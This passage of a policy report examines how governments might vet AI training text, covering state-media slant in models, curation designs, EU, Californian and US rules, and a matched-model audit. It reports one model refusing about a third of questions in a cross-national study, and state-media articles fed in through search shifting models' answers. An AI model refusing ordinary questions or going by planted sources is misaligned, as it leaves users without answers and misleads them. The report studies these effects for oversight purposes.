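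Refusals can also spread beyond the subjects that the censors care about. When Waight and colleagues repeated their 37-country study, which did not include China, DeepSeek V4 Pro refused 33.6% of the questions, compared with 2.5% for GPT-5.5, according to *Cross-National Audit*. The researchers excluded refused questions, so the slant they report for DeepSeek comes only from the questions it answered.

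The two bodies of research are compatible. GPT-3.5 refused none of Pan and Xu's questions in Chinese, yet in the study by Waight and colleagues its Chinese answers about China were usually more favourable than its English ones. Its American developer did not answer to a Chinese regulator, so the slant most likely came from the training text. Refusals were common only in models whose developers do answer to that regulator. A government can therefore influence foreign models through what it publishes and suppresses, but it needs power over the developer to stop a model from answering at all.

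### Citations in live search

Many chatbots now search the web before they answer, so they can pick up state media that was not in their training data. In an experiment on territorial disputes, Li and colleagues gave models articles from one country's state media along with the question. This moved the answers towards that country's claims without changing the models' weights. The effect was strongest with the English-language articles that states publish for foreigners.

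*Who Owns Digital News, and Who Gets Cited* (Carragher, 2026) found that seven AI systems favour a country's state-controlled news outlets when users ask in that country's language. The systems' citations were also 1.2 to 2.1 times as concentrated among outlets as readers' visits, on a standard index of market concentration. FDD's *AI-Amplified Narratives* (2026) reports that major AI services cited propaganda aligned with America's adversaries in most of their answers about international conflicts. FDD is a Washington think tank that campaigns for a hard line against those governments. An answer can also cite a source without agreeing with it.

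This resembles the pattern in the training studies, and the causes may overlap, since state media are usually free to read while many newspapers charge readers or block crawlers. But these findings are not evidence about what the models learned in training. A chatbot could still find state articles in a search even if a developer removed them all from its training corpus, and changing the search rankings would not affect what the model had already learned.

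## How could public vetting be organised to limit its own bias?

An authority that vets training text will sometimes be wrong and sometimes favour itself. Some designs make these errors easier to find and stop them from spreading to every model, though no design can prevent them.

### Offering text or requiring it

Developers can add an optional government corpus to the data they already have, whereas a mandatory one replaces that data. In the invented dam example, 7.9% of the web documents about the project were critical and none of the approved ones were. If a developer took a tenth of its dam documents from the approved corpus and the rest from the web, 7.1% would be critical (0.9 × 7.9%), and if it took half from each, about 4% would be. Even an optional corpus therefore dilutes criticism, but a developer who notices can restore the balance by reweighting the documents, which is impossible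 if approved text has replaced the web text.

Supporters of compulsion can correctly reply that careless developers won't choose vetted text, and that adding good text doesn't remove abuse images or planted documents. But these points justify compulsory rules only against those kinds of material. Vetted text that is offered as an option can also become a requirement in practice, for instance if a government buys only models trained on it.

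### Banned sources or permitted sources

A list of banned sources admits any site that nobody has examined, while a list of permitted sources excludes it. The difference matters because reviewers can examine hardly any sites. Common Crawl's archive for August 2026 covers 33.1 million registered domains. Spending ten minutes on each would take 5.5 million hours, or a year's work for about 3,000 people. One person could review about 10,000 sites in a year and would probably start with the well-known ones. A permitted list will therefore favour newspapers, universities and ministries over village blogs, even if the reviewer has no political bias.

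Errors in a banned list are also easier to notice than errors in a permitted list. Someone who finds an abusive page in a corpus can report the site it came from, but reading a corpus doesn't reveal which blogs a permitted list left out.

The main weakness of lists of banned sites is that text from those sites gets copied elsewhere, as Chinese state news has been copied far beyond official and news sites. Lists of permitted sites have the same problem, because a permitted newspaper can also print scripted articles. To catch copies, vetters would need to check documents instead of sites. This would also save the acceptable text lost under China's rule, which rejects a whole source if more than 5% of it is flagged.

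A vetting authority could label documents that fail a check instead of removing them. Baack and colleagues suggest that dataset builders can annotate such text and let later users decide what to do with it. For example, the authority could label a document as coming from a state-run outlet or containing racial abuse. A developer building a moderation tool might then keep the abuse, while one building a children's tutor might drop it. Labelling can't work for material that is illegal to possess. A label can also be as biased as a deletion, but a developer who disagrees with it can ignore it.

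### One curator or several

Several curators can correct one another's omissions, but the result depends on how they combine their decisions. Suppose each curator has a 20% chance of wrongly leaving out a legitimate topic and a 5% chance of letting in a harmful document, and that they decide independently:

| Who decides | Legitimate topic left out | Harmful document let in |
|---|---|---|
| One curator | 20% | 5% |
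| Three, and any one can admit | 0.8% | 14.3% |
| Three, by majority | 10.4% | 0.7% |
| Three, and all must agree | 48.8% | 0.01% |

No single admission rule is best for limiting both wrongful exclusion and wrongful inclusion. Letting any one curator admit a source makes sense for political and cultural text, where wrongful exclusion is the greater danger, but giving each curator a veto makes more sense for a short list of dangerous subjects.

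The curators also have to be independent. If one minister appoints all three, they will tend to leave out the same topics, and the chance that all three omit a given topic could rise from 0.8% to nearly 20%. Different mandates help more than extra staff, so a national library, a council for minority languages and a press association would make a better panel than three departments of one ministry.

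BLOOM, an open multilingual model from 2022, came from a large collaboration of this kind. Washington describes how its builders relied on people from particular language communities to find text, because few outsiders knew where to look for sources in languages such as those of the Niger-Congo family. They also sought the views of people described in the data. The resulting corpus, ROOTS, holds 1.6 terabytes in 59 languages, including programming languages.

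A panel can still neglect groups that have no seat on it, as Taiwan's corpus neglects Vietnamese and Indonesian. An authority could partly correct this by filling a fixed share of the corpus with random pages from a web crawl, which no panel member has to select. It could also publish each curator's contribution separately, so that developers can change the proportions.

Washington's first recommendation, to avoid "training data monocultures", is aimed at firms that all train on the same scraped English text, but it applies equally to a single official corpus that every developer must use. Washington also accepts that there is no single correct way to curate, because language varies with time, place and culture. That is a good reason against appointing a single curator.

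### Reasons and appeals

Baack and colleagues advise dataset builders to state the values behind their filters, explain every step and publish the code. They point out that "high-quality data" means nothing until someone says what the data are for. A public authority could go further and keep a register of every source it excludes, recording the rule each source broke, the date, the official responsible and the amount of text lost. Outsiders could then see which kinds of document had no chance of inclusion.

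Publishing such a register could direct people to abusive sites and help attackers learn how to avoid detection. Listing those cases in a confidential annex, open to a judge or an independent inspector, would reduce these risks. The law would have to define what belongs in the annex so that the authority couldn't put a newspaper there just because its reporting is embarrassing.

Existing proposals for redress mostly help people remove their data from a corpus. Baack and colleagues recommend that builders let people check whether their data are in a dataset, without needing technical skill, and ask for removal after release. A vetted corpus should also let excluded sources, such as a newspaper or a village association, appeal for inclusion to a body that didn't make the original decision.

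A successful appeal comes too late for any model that has already finished training. The developer can add the missing text in continued pretraining, or wait for the next model. Baack and colleagues warn that removals make a dataset harder to reproduce unless the builders document them, and the same is true of additions. Numbered versions with a log of changes would show which models were trained before the correction.

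### How far is a corpus like a library?

Public libraries have long chosen texts for other people, and many publish a selection policy that sets out what they collect, who decides and how a reader can challenge a decision. In 1953, the American librarian Lester Asheim distinguished a selector, who looks for reasons to keep a book, from a censor, who looks for reasons to reject it. A vetting scheme that requires a reason for each exclusion, but none for each inclusion, takes the selector's approach.

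Washington suggests two kinds of library as models. A public library serves the needs of its area, which suits a corpus for a local service. A national library preserves a country's knowledge over time, and Washington finds this the better comparison for a general model. One example is the National Recording Registry at the Library of Congress, which takes nominations from the public. A national corpus could do the same, although organised groups would probably send in the most nominations.

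The comparison with a library fails in several respects. A library reader can see who wrote a book, compare it with others and decide which to believe, whereas a language model blends its sources and usually can't trace an answer to one of them. Quantity also matters more in a corpus. If a library owns 40 copies of a minister's memoirs and one copy of a critic's book, a reader can still borrow the critic's, but a model trained on that collection would learn the minister's version far better.

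A reader can get a book their library lacks from another library or a shop, but the user of a model trained on a compulsory corpus can't add to what it learned. It is also harder for a developer to remove one document's influence from a finished model than for a librarian to withdraw a book.

Washington also wants training data to provide "balanced and positive representations of everyone". Good libraries, by contrast, keep hostile books because historians need them. An accurate report on a corrupt mayor is not positive, so a public authority with a duty to ensure positive representation would have a respectable reason to exclude its critics.

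### Rules that leave the choice to developers

Governments can also regulate training data without choosing any of it. They can set a standard the data must meet, require developers to describe the data, or test the finished model.

#### Europe's standard for high-risk systems

The European Union's AI Act sets a standard for the data used in "high-risk" systems, such as software that ranks job applicants. The current text, in the European Commission's *Article 10*, requires data to be "relevant, sufficiently representative" and, as far as possible, complete and free of errors for the system's intended purpose. The developer therefore has to specify what the data should represent. For example, data for a system that ranks applicants for nursing jobs in Portugal have to suit those applicants, not the whole web.

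Developers must also record what they assume the data represent, examine the data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and identify gaps that would prevent compliance. China's standards have no comparable requirement to look for missing material. Developers can meet the European standard with a combination of datasets, so they could include one-sided official text if the combined data complied.

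The rules don't apply yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but an amending law postponed them, as White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act* explains. The European Parliament's timeline, *AI Act* (2025, updated October 2026), gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for systems on the Act's list of sensitive uses and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. The rules were delayed partly because the technical standards are late. Only one had come out by October 2026, and it covers quality management, so developers still have no agreed measure of "sufficiently representative".

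An ordinary chatbot usually isn't a high-risk system, and it has no single purpose to judge its corpus against. A firm that builds a recruitment tool on someone else's language model may know little about the pretraining text, and Article 10 doesn't specify how far back the firm has to trace the data.

The amending law did remove one obstacle to checking general models for bias. A developer often can't tell whether a model treats an ethnic or religious group badly without data on who belongs to it, and European privacy law restricts the use of such data. Previously, only developers of high-risk systems had a narrow permission to use sensitive data to find and correct bias. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) extends that permission to developers of other AI systems and models. But the new provision doesn't require developers to look for bias, according to the text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's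 *AI Act Documents*.

#### Europe's public summaries

Developers of general-purpose models have a different duty, which is to publish a summary of their training content. The European Commission's *Explanatory Notice and Template for the Public Summary of Training Content* (2025) sets out the form. One of its aims is to help firms that build on a model assess how diverse its data are. A developer has to give:

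- the approximate amount of text, in one of three bands, and the languages it covers
- the name of each large public dataset, meaning one with more than 3% of the public data of its type
- the top 10% of the sites that the developer's own crawlers copied, ranked by amount of content (smaller firms list the top 5% or 1,000 sites, whichever is fewer)
- whether it used licensed text, users' data or machine-written text
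- its measures for respecting opt-outs and removing illegal content

These summaries can show that a developer used a particular national corpus or crawled a state news agency heavily, but they show much less about balance. The middle size band for text runs from 1 billion to 10 trillion tokens, so Taiwan's corpus of 6.5 billion tokens and Olmo 3's main pretraining corpus of 5.9 trillion are both in it. Developers don't have to give the proportions of their sources. For licensed text, they only have to say that they have a deal and what type of content it covers, such as text or images, so readers can't tell which newspapers are included.

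The list of sites also has a large gap, because it covers only pages that the developer crawled or paid someone to crawl. A developer that trains on Common Crawl's archive can name and link to the archive without listing any of the sites in it. If it used only part of the archive, it has to describe how it chose that part, but only in general terms. The section on illegal content explicitly excludes selecting data to make a model more capable, which is what quality filters do.

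Compliance was slow at first. In *Quality Assessment of Public Summary of Training Content for GPAI models*, Blankvoort, Pandit and Gahntz (2026) found only four summaries in January 2026, plus a similar document from Microsoft. They found none from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta, Mistral or xAI. They scored each document on 242 points. The summary for Apertus, the Swiss model, scored highest, with 93% for transparency and 97% for usefulness, while Microsoft's document got 33% and 25%. Asked whether it had used public data to train the model, Microsoft wrote that it follows all relevant laws on personal information.

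A high score measures how well a developer filled in the form, not whether the data are balanced. The image company Bria scored 87% and 95% partly because it used only licensed data, and the form has few questions about such data.

The European Commission's AI Office has been able to enforce the duty since 2 August 2026, with fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. By that month, the same research group had assessed 39 summaries and counted 20 as missing (AI Accountability Lab, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing*). Google, Anthropic and Mistral had published theirs, but the researchers found the pages almost by accident. The group's running list, *GPAI Training Transparency*, has since grown to 80.

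California has a looser rule of the same kind. Its law AB 2013 requires high-level summaries of training data but no searchable list of works (Popular AI, 2026, *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*). Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging the law. A judge refused to suspend enforcement against xAI, and in November 2026 the company asked an appeals court to overturn that decision.

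#### American purchasing rules

The US federal government sets standards for the language models it buys. On 23 July 2025, President Trump signed an executive order, Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government, requiring agencies to buy only language models that are truthful and ideologically neutral. Developers may not deliberately build partisan judgments into a model's answers unless the user asks for them or can readily see them. In guidance issued in December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies to obtain documents about how a model works and a way for users to report bad answers. Neither the order nor the guidance lists approved training data.

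Testing a model's answers covers everything that shaped it, including post-training, and leaves developers free to choose their training text. But the tester has to define neutrality, and the order's definition already takes a side in American politics, since its example of an ideological dogma is "diversity, equity and inclusion". Although the order formally covers only what agencies buy, a company that sells one model to everyone may change it for all its customers to keep a federal contract.

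Each of these rules would detect some biases and miss others:

| Rule | What it can detect | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|
| EU standard for high-risk systems | Groups missing from data for a stated use | Gaps in ordinary chatbots |
| EU public summary | Main datasets and the most heavily crawled sites | Proportions, and most of what filters removed |
| California's summary | Sources and collection dates in outline | Individual works, and any slant |
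| US purchasing rules | Slanted answers to questions that testers ask | Whether the corpus caused the slant, and facts nobody asks about |

### An audit with matched models

None of these rules shows what a model would have learned from different text. An auditor could find out by training three otherwise identical small models, one on approved text, one on web text and one on an even mixture of the two. Open-sci-ref compared openly licensed corpora with web corpora in much the same way, but it tested only the models' skill.

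The three corpora need to contain the same amount of unique text. Taiwan's corpus has 6.5 billion tokens, so an auditor would have to repeat it about 15 times to train a model on 100 billion. If the web model were trained on each page only once, the audit would partly measure the effect of repetition. The auditor should therefore cut the web sample and the mixture to 6.5 billion tokens and repeat them equally often. Training a further model on 100 billion tokens of unrepeated web text would show how much a developer loses by having so little text. The auditor should also train each model at least three times from different random starting points, because results vary by chance.

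The cost depends mainly on the size of the models. Training takes about 6 × N × D arithmetic operations, where N is the number of weights and D the number of tokens. The estimates below use the scales of three earlier studies and assume processors that do 400 trillion useful operations a second and rent for $2.50 an hour:

| Scale | Study of that scale | Processor-hours per run | Cost per run | Cost of nine runs |
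|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion weights, 100 billion tokens | Fan and colleagues, on opt-outs | 625 | $1,600 | $14,000 |
| 1.7 billion weights, 300 billion tokens | Nezhurina and colleagues, on open licences | 2,100 | $5,300 | $48,000 |
| 6.9 billion weights, 550 billion tokens | O'Brien and colleagues, on dangerous knowledge | 15,800 | $40,000 | $360,000 |

These figures leave out staff, failed runs and data preparation. At the smallest scale, paying people to write and judge the tests would probably cost more than the computing.

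#### What the auditor would compare

To measure harmful output, the auditor could give every model the same provocative prompts and have people rate the continuations. The classifier that filtered the corpus is less suitable for this because it would miss the same kinds of harm it missed in the corpus. The auditor should also test how well each model recognises abuse, since heavy filtering can make a model's output politer but the model worse at recognising abuse.

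Testing factual coverage requires a list of facts from outside both corpora, such as court records, foreign newspapers and the archives of opposition groups. The auditor would pair each true statement with a plausible false one and check which the model finds more probable, which works even for models too small to answer questions. Half the facts should concern subjects on which the authority has an interest, and half should be about ordinary matters. Suppose the results were:

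| Model | Ordinary facts right | Sensitive facts right |
|---|---|---|
| Web text | 70% | 68% |
| Approved text | 66% | 52% |
| Difference | 4 points | 16 points |

The approved corpus produces a slightly weaker model in general, which accounts for about 4 points of the loss. The other 12 points are specific to sensitive subjects. With 500 facts of each kind, the sampling error on the 12-point figure is about 4 points, so chance would be an unlikely explanation. Testing the mixed model would show how much of the loss a developer could recover by adding web text.

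Models can answer the same political question differently in different languages, so they need testing in every language that the corpora cover well. All the models would first need the same brief training on neutral sample answers so that they respond to questions. Judges who don't know which model wrote an answer could then rate how favourable it is to the government, to its opponents and to other countries' governments. The ratings would show the direction of any difference between the corpora, but not which answers are fair.

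To check for bias against dialects, the auditor could test each model on transcripts of ordinary speech from different communities, using transcripts that are in none of the corpora, and measure how much worse it predicts them than standard text on similar subjects. A model trained on official documents will probably predict all speech badly, so an unusually large gap for one community would be the sign of bias.

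The authority that chose the text should not run the audit, and the auditor should keep some of its questions secret. Curators who knew every question could add a few documents that answer them and leave other gaps unfilled.

#### What small models may miss

When an audit compares small models, finding a difference is stronger evidence than finding none. A model with 1.5 billion weights learns few rare facts from any corpus, so the web model and the approved model may both fail to answer questions about a suppressed safety report. Larger models also remember text after fewer repetitions, so scripted phrases that barely affect a small model may affect a large one more. Rankings can change with size too, as they did in the open-sci-ref comparison. Running the audit at two or three sizes would show whether a gap grows or shrinks with size, but not how large it would be in a model hundreds of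 times larger.

An auditor could also continue the pretraining of a large open model on each corpus, as Waight and colleagues did with scripted Chinese news. This would show whether approved text shifts a capable model's opinions, but it would be a poor test of omissions because the model would already know much of what the approved corpus left out.
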